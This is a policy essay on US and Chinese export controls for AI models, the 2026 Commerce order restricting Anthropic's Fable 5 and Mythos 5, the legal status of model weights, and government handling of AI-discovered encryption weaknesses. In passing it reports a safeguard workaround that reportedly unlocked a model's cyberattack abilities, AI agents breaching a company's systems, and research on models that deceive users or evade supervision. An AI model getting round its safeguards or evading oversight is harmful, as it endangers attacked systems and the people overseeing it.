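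Suppose a company in San Francisco trains a language model, and its researchers write a paper about the training method. Once they post the paper online, it is published, and readers in any country can have it. Before then, the fundamental research exclusion can cover the draft, which would let a Chinese engineer in the same office read it without a license.

The company also posts its training code under an open-source license. The code counts as published in the same way, unless it includes encryption that falls under the exception. The exclusion covers only what the company released, so a better version it uses internally is still subject to the EAR.

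Next, the company releases the weights of its smaller model, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. If weights are "technology" or "software," posting them for anyone to copy publishes them. But a company that makes users promise not to pass the weights on has restricted their further dissemination, so it may not be able to use the exclusion.

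The company keeps the weights of its larger model on its own servers. Neither exclusion applies, because it has not published them and does not intend to. The company still may not need a license to send them abroad, because most items subject to the EAR are not on the Commerce Department's control list and can go to most countries without one. But the department can add items to the list, and in January 2025 it added some closed weights.

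Under such a control, the company might need a license to send the weights to one engineer in India, but not to post them where anyone can download them.

### The 2025 diffusion rule

The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in its last days in office. Most of the rule dealt with advanced chips, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also added an entry to the control list for the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models."

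The entry covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text, that the model processes. A model with a trillion weights would therefore reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

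BIS did not control weights that anyone could freely obtain (Akin Gump, *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*). It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, even if they had passed the threshold (the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). Each time someone released a better open model, BIS would have controlled fewer closed ones.

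A license exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries send controlled weights to many places if they stored the weights securely. The rule also covered some models trained abroad on American chips. But it did not stop foreigners from using a model remotely. The rule's guidelines for foreign data centers, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), allowed access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's computers. The guidelines also exempted "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code."

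The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply with it. In May 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The guidance BIS issued at the same time was about chips.

Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule but never finished doing so. A year later, GAO, Congress's auditing office, found the rule still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the policy of not enforcing the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress.

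BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Therefore, when the government decided that two commercial models were dangerous, it had no general rule on weights that it was willing to enforce.

### The order to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, not to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license. Anthropic had just released the two models, which could find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Fable 5 had safeguards against such misuse. The order applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter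 to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not check every user's nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). The immediate cause was a reported workaround for Fable 5's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies testing the model had found the workaround, which opened up the model's full abilities for cyberattacks.

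Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described something much less serious. The technique the company had reviewed amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. It had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The two accounts may describe different tests, and outsiders had little basis for choosing between them.

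Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." It thought that recalling models over one narrow workaround would essentially stop every leading company from releasing new ones.

On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He withdrew all the controls on June 30, after what Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* described as a joint national security review. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, according to the German broadcaster DW. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1.

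### The legal theory

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorizes interim controls on "emerging or foundational" technologies essential to national security. The other, in the EAR, lets BIS inform a company that it needs a license if an item might reach a foreign military intelligence service.

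Lawyers call such notices "is informed" letters. Commerce had often sent them to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) described the method as ordinary but the breadth of this order as unprecedented, because nobody had needed a license for these models before.

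Mayer Brown questioned whether a model is something BIS can control. Under the EAR, "technology" means information required to develop, produce or use another item. A machine tool's manual fits this definition, but Lutnick had not named any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was required. The 2025 rule had controlled weights but had not settled whether the model itself was technology.

Remote access was a bigger difficulty, because Anthropic's customers send requests and receive answers while the weights stay under Anthropic's control. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought BIS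 lacked that power. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as extending laws on transfers of technology to "mere usage."

The worldwide scope also fit poorly with the provision on military intelligence, which concerns specific countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern. Officials could also argue that a Chinese agent might sign up from Canada, but that risk is a better reason to check customers carefully than to require a license for every Canadian.

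Of these objections, the one about remote access seems the strongest, because companies had relied on the bureau's own published view for years.

Members of Congress also questioned the procedure, and in a June 18 letter they called the action a significant new use of export authority (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

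Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action, which makes such cases hard to bring. Lutnick's withdrawal of the controls may also have left the court with nothing to decide.

### Why neither exclusion protected the models

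Anthropic had let the public use the models but had not published the weights. The exclusion covers the information people receive through a subscription open to anyone. Anthropic's subscribers received the models' answers, which might be publishable, but not the models themselves.

The fundamental research exclusion did not cover the model weights because Anthropic had developed the models to sell access and did not intend to publish the weights. Its scientists may well have done fundamental research along the way and could publish papers on it, but those papers would not have brought the weights under the exclusion.

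NSDD-189 would not have helped either, because these were commercial products and not federally funded research.

If Anthropic had posted Fable 5's weights on a public website before June 12, Lutnick's position would have been weaker. The EAR provision he used applies only to items subject to the EAR, and published technology is not. The order would also have been almost useless, because people around the world could already have copied the weights.

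### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The executive order expressly did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." An article in Just Security noted that it cited no statute that could support a licensing system, and predicted that courts would quickly block one. Lutnick then used export law to achieve a result similar to licensing for two models, and lifted the controls himself 18 days later.

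At the government's request, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, on June 26 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. In July the administration approved a wider release. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), Adam Conner argued that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened other companies, so the framework was voluntary "in name only." He accepted that the government might have had a legitimate reason to restrict Mythos, but wanted Congress to set up a process with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

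The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders therefore don't know which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6. It is harder to tell whether the phrase also describes the framework, because a company's freedom to refuse depends on its unpublished terms.

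Trump's AI framework appears to exclude open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). This raises the question of how the White House would deal with advanced open models from Chinese companies, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. American officials cannot count on those companies to cooperate voluntarily.

### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Like the EAR, the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases.

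The draft treats new releases differently from the American rules. It would simplify licensing for Chinese companies' open-source exports, which implies that some companies would need a license before releasing a restricted technology for the first time. Under the EAR, a company can ordinarily publish its own unclassified technology without seeking permission.

China's draft would cover deploying a restricted model abroad but leave foreigners free to use one through a website, app or API. This approach to remote use is close to the American diffusion rule of 2025 and nearly the opposite of Lutnick's order. The draft may still change, but exporters of the listed technologies already have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

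### Whether open weights are publications

Under the current EAR, openly released weights very probably count as published. The exclusion for published material covers technology and software, whether or not people can read them, and BIS left open weights uncontrolled even when it wrote a rule specifically about weights. Researchers also use open weights much as they use other published material. They can examine how a model works, check its developer's claims and build on it, which they cannot do nearly as well through an API.

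One argument against treating published weights like a published paper is that anyone who downloads the weights has a working model. A paper may explain how to build one, but the reader still needs data, chips and skilled engineers. The EAR already treat computer files for making guns differently from other published information for a similar reason, so the government could make an exception for dangerous weights too. But unlike a gun file, which has one obvious use, the same weights can help a student with chemistry or a criminal with a cyberattack.

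Such an exception would have to apply before release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls can work only at certain points. If weights are speech, requiring a license to publish them would therefore face the constitutional objection to restricting speech in advance.

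Lawyers disagree about whether weights are speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also accepted that the government had more room to regulate what code does. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights are different from source code because they work mainly as instructions for machines, and people learn little by reading billions of numbers.

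An article in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models have a strong claim to be "pure speech" because they are built from human expression, though it acknowledges that this is contestable. If courts agreed, they would apply their strictest test to any restriction. One weakness of this argument is that a model can produce opinions neither its developer nor its user holds. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* concludes that such outputs are not well understood as one human communicating with another, but it does not rule out First Amendment limits on laws about weights.

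Rozenshtein has the better argument about weights that people download only to run a model. His argument is weaker when a researcher publishes weights so that others can test a finding, because the weights are then part of the evidence for a scientific claim. A law that required a license for all releases would cover both kinds.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system without waiting for courts to settle the question. These could include clear standards, quick decisions, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify each refusal. Lutnick's order to Anthropic had a stated legal basis but no published standard for what would make a model safe enough to release.

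## Do the Corson panel's tests fit frontier AI companies?

The Corson panel dealt with universities that wanted to publish and officials who wanted to stop some of them. Frontier AI companies already keep secret the weights of their best models and much of what they know about training, because competitors could use either to build the same product. The 1982 choice between open universities and state control therefore doesn't fit them. An official worried about an AI company may want to restrict what it publishes, but may instead want it to guard its secrets better or, as Commerce Secretary Lutnick did in June 2026, to stop selling something.

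The panel's argument and recommendations depended on four assumptions about university research:

- Open science had helped to produce the American lead.
- It was a minor channel for technology reaching the Soviet Union.
- The government could classify dangerous work because it was paying for it.
- The dangerous areas were few, and officials could define them narrowly.

The panel did not claim that any of this was true of private companies. Extending its reasoning to them means checking each assumption again.

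### Openness and the American lead

Open publication greatly helped AI advance. *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by eight Google researchers, introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI and Chinese competitors built on it.

It is harder to credit openness with the lead that American companies have now. The companies with the strongest models don't release the weights. This suggests that a company can stay ahead without publishing its best work, but it doesn't prove that secrecy put these companies ahead, because they also have a great deal of money and computing power.

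The US lead over China may be short. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, one unnamed source pointed to estimates that China's models are 90 days behind. The story also reports that a pause in cryptography research had set Anthropic back nearly two months. If the estimate is right and holds for cryptography, the pause used up about two-thirds of the lead. One anonymous remark is weak evidence, but even a one-year lead would leave little time to keep a discovery secret before a rival made it too.

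The panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security through secrecy," and a frontier AI company can have some of both. Its researchers can share results with one another and turn them into products within months, without telling anyone outside. But outsiders can't correct results they don't see, and their corrections matter especially in cryptography. In a joint December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them."

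### How AI technology reaches rivals

The National Academies panel distinguished four kinds of information that a foreign government might want from researchers: scientific theory, knowledge of who is making progress on what, information built into equipment, and know-how. AI papers mostly convey the first two. Model weights are more like equipment, because someone can use them without understanding how they work.

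Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, is one of today's main channels of technology transfer and had no close equivalent in 1982. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

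Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said Washington considered it the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Like Inman's estimates in 1982, these are informed opinions, and they do not establish how much of the progress came from distillation.

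In the panel's terms, distillation makes absorption much easier, because the new model is trained directly on the answers. The accusation does not show the last step, that a Chinese weapon improved.

Distillation would continue even if American companies stopped publishing papers, because it depends on the access to models that they sell. This supports the panel's view that restricting papers would often fail to block the route by which technology actually leaks. But the panel also expected companies to protect their discoveries for commercial reasons, and here their commercial interest in selling answers lets others copy their models' abilities.

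Chinese developers have also rented Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, which gives them computing power but no new knowledge. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected to take a year or more between major releases, twice as long as before, if it lost this access entirely. If so, a shortage of chips probably holds Moonshot back more than anything missing from the open literature.

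Theft could convey far more at once. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal American companies' work on breaking encryption, and that the companies are responsible for their own security. In October 2026, eSecurity Planet reported that AI agents run by a security startup, Cathedral, had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact details but no weights or source code, and thought Cathedral had overstated the risk. The intrusion provides little evidence of how well the weights are protected against a foreign intelligence service.

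An engineer who moves to a competitor is the closest modern equivalent of the foreign scholar who spent a year in an American laboratory. The engineer may take no files but still remember which training runs failed and why. As in 1982, transfers of this kind of know-how leave little trace, so a small number of documented cases would not show that they are rare.

Frontier companies' published papers probably convey less of value than these other channels do, but this is weaker evidence for openness than the panel had. University scientists in 1982 published most of what they found, and the intelligence agencies still could not point to a serious loss through open communication. AI companies hold back what their rivals want most, so the fact that little has leaked through their papers doesn't show that they could safely publish the rest.

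The panel also warned that an adversary can shift its effort to the least guarded channel. If the government cuts off access to rented chips, distillation and theft may become more attractive.

### The encryption discoveries of 2026

The best test of the panel's reasoning came in encryption research, where it had accepted voluntary review. Over a few months in 2026, AI companies made several discoveries in the field and handled them in very different ways.

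An Anthropic researcher working with the company's Mythos Preview model found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to resist quantum computers. The company told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies of its research to the government and industry. It released the results in July, and news of the attack went out at the same time on a public mailing list of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards.

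On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind NIST's main standards for resisting quantum computers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company had sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on November 16. It published the papers so that other researchers could check them.

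The most important paper describes a quantum algorithm for attacking structured lattices. The size of such a lattice problem depends on the size of each component, *n*, and the number of components, *k*. For a fixed *k*, the algorithm's running time grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. This is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected. But the two NIST standards in question keep *n* at 256 and increase *k* for more security, so the algorithm does not provide a practical attack on them.

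The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the amount of computation the attack needs as "galactic." The group, a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a 302-digit number, would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks would need much less computation and are already impractical. Anthropic's other papers strengthened the case for a slower kind of lattice cryptography.

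Anthropic itself appears to have decided to publish. The government received drafts two weeks early, but neither Otto nor the review group describes it as approving them. The government may have had private influence, since Geo News reported that the company had paused its cryptography research in October. If that report is right, the pause did not stop Anthropic from publishing these papers.

Anthropic and OpenAI had found other weaknesses, which they did not publish. On December 2, the White House cyber office (ONCD) and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use." The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to switch to quantum-resistant encryption faster. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA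 told them in its guidance to remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites widely use.

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had reported them to the government and worked with it in "close consultation on what to disclose and when." They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

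The NSA had gone beyond consultation. Geo News reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request, but VandeHei writes that it was unclear whether every company had done so. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a *New York Times* report that the agency also wanted future work confined to a small team in close contact with it.

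So Anthropic decided what to publish about HAWK and lattices, while the companies and the government decided together what to withhold about the other weaknesses. It is hard to judge how free the companies were. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA meant its proposals for future research to be formal requirements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided that it should make such choices itself.

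Under the voluntary system of 1981, the NSA could only ask for changes to finished papers. In 2026 the agency went much further and asked companies to stop the research. It was also considering a right to see significant findings first, which would address its old worry about a "blockbuster" paper.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, accuses the government of telling the public just enough to cause alarm. Neither NIST nor the companies named the affected methods, and Soghoian understood that the experts who knew had promised to keep quiet, so others had to guess. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be a way to attack a common type of elliptic-curve encryption without a quantum computer. Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA were affected. Soghoian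 worried that organizations would rush to replace their encryption and take down important systems in the process.

He also asked whether the NSA, which both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, already knew about the weaknesses, since the companies say they have always existed. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. Soghoian wants NIST to speak for the government and outside cryptographers to be briefed and free to talk.

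### Classification without federal funding

The Corson panel could treat classification as a last resort because the government paid for most of the research under discussion. But the government ordinarily can't classify a weakness that Anthropic finds with its own staff, model and computers. The Atomic Energy Act would not apply, and the Invention Secrecy Act would matter only if Anthropic tried to patent the attack.

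The NSA's proposals might get around this. One would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies. According to Reuters, the government often requires clearances for private-sector employees who work on its sensitive projects but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. One source said some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. If a company agreed to let the NSA direct its research, officials might be able to argue that the government controlled the results. Without such an agreement, they would probably need a new statute.

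Suppose a professor with an NSF grant found the same weakness that Anthropic found. NSDD-189 would bar the NSF from imposing a clearance requirement on the unclassified project unless a statute allowed it, but the government could classify the result because it had paid for the work. The government would have trouble classifying Anthropic's discovery, but the directive does not protect the company from informal pressure.

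Voluntary review is therefore the part of the Corson report that best fits frontier AI companies. A handful of AI companies doing cryptography meet the panel's conditions for it fairly well, since the field is still small and its researchers can see the military significance of their work. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to deal with an unexpected encryption crisis.

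But review is voluntary only if a company can refuse. The companies now cooperating had all seen Lutnick's June order to Anthropic. After that, an agency does not need to mention a penalty when it asks for cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI may well agree with the NSA about the danger, as Altman's comments suggest, but outsiders can't tell whether they are cooperating because they agree or because they are being cautious.

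Companies are also better able than universities to enforce restrictions. The Corson panel noted that universities and most civilian research organizations could not keep track of people and information. A frontier AI company can log who opens a file and limit who enters a room, so controls that would have been impractical on a campus in 1982 may be practical at a company, whether or not they are desirable.

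### Drawing the line around dangerous research

Altman called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government has a strong interest in it. This sounds like one of Corson's narrow areas with high walls. But the area is hard to keep narrow, because AI companies do not build separate models for cryptography. ONCD, NSA, and CISA traced the problem to models that could solve some of the hardest open problems in mathematics.

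A result in pure theory can also matter for encryption. OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain logic problems. Researchers then used the refutation to develop somewhat faster attacks on structured lattices with ordinary computers, as the Cryptography Incident Review Group mentions in a footnote. Because the original result was not in cryptography, a rule restricting it would have had to cover much of theoretical computer science.

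Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used encryption. Restricting how models are used is narrower than restricting a field of research, but it has a similar difficulty, because an engineer checking whether a bank's encryption is sound may ask a model the same questions as someone planning to break it.

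JASON's advice to the NSF concerned university research, so it does not settle what to do about companies. But JASON's 2019 objection to controlling AI as a field applies to companies too. Its later proposal to judge individual projects would be easier to use in a company, where managers already decide which projects get staff and computing power.

### The four criteria applied

The Corson panel would have left research unrestricted unless it met all four of the panel's criteria. These criteria work better for some of the things AI companies hold than for others.

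| | Quick to reach use | Military use, or dual-use production | Significant near-term gain for an adversary | No other uncontrolled source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published training method | Yes | Usually | Sometimes | No |
| Frontier model's weights | Yes | Depends on the model | Likely, with enough chips | Only while the lead lasts |
| Training know-how | Yes | Yes | Likely, with enough chips | Partly |
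| Anthropic's lattice attack | Yes | Yes | No | No, once published |
| Withheld encryption weaknesses | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

A training method that a company has already published fails the panel's test for restriction, since foreigners can already get it. The test is more useful before publication. Suppose a company finds a way to train models with 10% less computing power. A rival's military would gain little from this in the near term, and other companies might find the method within months, so the panel's criteria would favor letting the company publish. They would favor caution if the method cut the computing power needed a hundredfold and nobody else was close to finding it.

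Model weights fit the panel's criteria awkwardly. The test for dual-use technology covered production techniques, and weights are a product, so they would have to qualify through a direct military use, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. An adversary may benefit from a model that can do this as soon as it has the weights and the computers to run them. Weights would stop meeting the last criterion once a foreign company or an open model could do the same things, because restricting the American weights would then achieve little.

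The panel's remedies would not help much with weights either. A 60-day review lets an official suggest changes to a paper, but nobody can edit a few sentences out of a trained model. A publication rule also would not prevent theft, which is the main danger for weights that a company never meant to release.

Training know-how is the closest match to the panel's gray area. It concerns production, is quickly put to use, and passes between people who work together. The panel's remedy was to bar citizens of certain countries from sensitive projects. This could badly hurt frontier AI companies, because they employ foreign experts all over the world. According to Reuters, the NSA's rules would force them either to seek exemptions or to leave key research to American staff. The remedy also depends on a government contract to set the terms, and a privately funded project has no such contract.

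The lattice attack meets the panel's criteria on speed and military use but gives no one a near-term advantage. Anthropic published it, as the panel would have advised.

The withheld weaknesses are harder to judge. Officials denied an immediate and widespread threat, which doesn't rule out a narrow or later one. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Two American companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that a capable foreign company could find them too, though it doesn't show that one has.

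The criteria also leave out the harm that secrecy can do to the public, because they measure only what an adversary would gain from information. Keeping a radar design secret does the public little harm, but if a flaw in the encryption that banks and hospitals use is kept secret, they remain exposed for as long as they don't know what to replace.

Cryptographers usually handle this by telling those who can fix a flaw before publishing it, a practice called responsible disclosure. That was simple for HAWK, which was still a proposal. Replacing encryption across the internet will take much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the change in their own systems up from several years away to the first half of 2027, and other organizations may be slower. The panel's 60-day review period would end long before then. A temporary limit on publishing the method is reasonable in such a case, but it should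 have an end date or a condition for lifting it, and the companies have announced neither.

### Secrecy and outside safety research

Outside cryptographers had drafts of Anthropic's lattice papers for two weeks before publication. They used AI models to estimate the resources the attack would need, found it far from practical, and said so publicly on the day the papers came out. They could not do the same for the withheld findings, so rumors spread about those.

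The review group asked AI companies to report their failed attempts to break systems as well as their successes, including which systems they had targeted, what they had tried and how much effort they had put in. A failed attack can be useful evidence that a system is sound, but only if outsiders know how serious the attempt was. Other researchers get none of this information if a company reports its discoveries only to the NSA.

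Some of the paused research was also safety testing. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and they said they test cryptographic abilities so that they know about them before release. A company that stops this testing may release a model without knowing how well it can break codes. If only people with clearances can run the tests, fewer people will be able to check the company's conclusions, and many of the foreign scientists who might have caught a mistake will be excluded.

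The same trade-off applies to research on whether models deceive their users or evade supervision. Independent researchers can examine open weights closely, but they need a company's permission to study a closed model in the same depth. Stronger protection for weights makes that permission more important. A company can still admit a few trusted researchers to a secure system, but then the company, or an agency, chooses who can scrutinize the model.

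### Competing proposals

People who want AI research to stay open make arguments close to the Corson panel's. Castro (2026), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington research institute, warns in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that keeping researchers from finding vulnerabilities could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Castro wants both open research and responsible disclosure. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," so foreign AI companies would do the work that Americans could not.

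This is a strong argument against stopping the research. It is a weaker argument for publishing every method immediately, and responsible disclosure already involves some delay. It also doesn't apply to model weights. Chinese mathematicians can rediscover a theorem with talent and patience, but to reproduce a frontier model they would also need an enormous number of chips.

Another approach is to guard the weights and a few key methods closely and leave the rest unrestricted. Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues set out how to do this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study. They identified 38 ways to attack a company's weights and described five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand most operations by the most capable states. Among other measures, they recommended keeping all copies on a few closely controlled systems and giving fewer people access.

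This follows the logic of few high walls, and it restricts no one's publications if the company did not intend to release the weights. Also banning companies from releasing weights they want to publish would be much more controversial, and the First Amendment protections that Vagle proposes would then be important.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AI companies' security was far too weak to keep their model weights and algorithmic secrets from China, and he expected the government to take a leading part in a national AI project by 2027 or 2028. He did not think any startup could be trusted to handle superintelligence alone.

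Soghoian described the NSA's proposals as "nationalising" AI encryption research, but they are much more limited. The companies would keep their models and staff, while the agency would influence who worked on that research and who learned the results. VandeHei compared the government's wider, mostly hidden scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime," but thought the handling of the encryption problem looked like "smart, proactive thinking."

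Government control could protect secrets better than a company can. It would also concentrate the decisions in agencies that have their own reasons for secrecy, and for encryption those reasons conflict with the public's need to know. The Corson panel's requirement that agencies record and count their restrictions would be a modest start, because nobody outside the government can now tell how many models or results it has held back.

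Adam Conner's proposal for a process set up by Congress starts from the companies rather than from research. The Corson report assumes that the government can fall back on classification because it paid for the work. That assumption fits frontier AI worst, and Conner's proposal addresses it, though not as a reply to the report. Congress could specify by statute which discoveries a company must report, how long officials may ask it to wait, and who hears an appeal. It would still have to define those discoveries narrowly, and the lattice attack that grew out of a theorem about logic problems shows how hard that would be.
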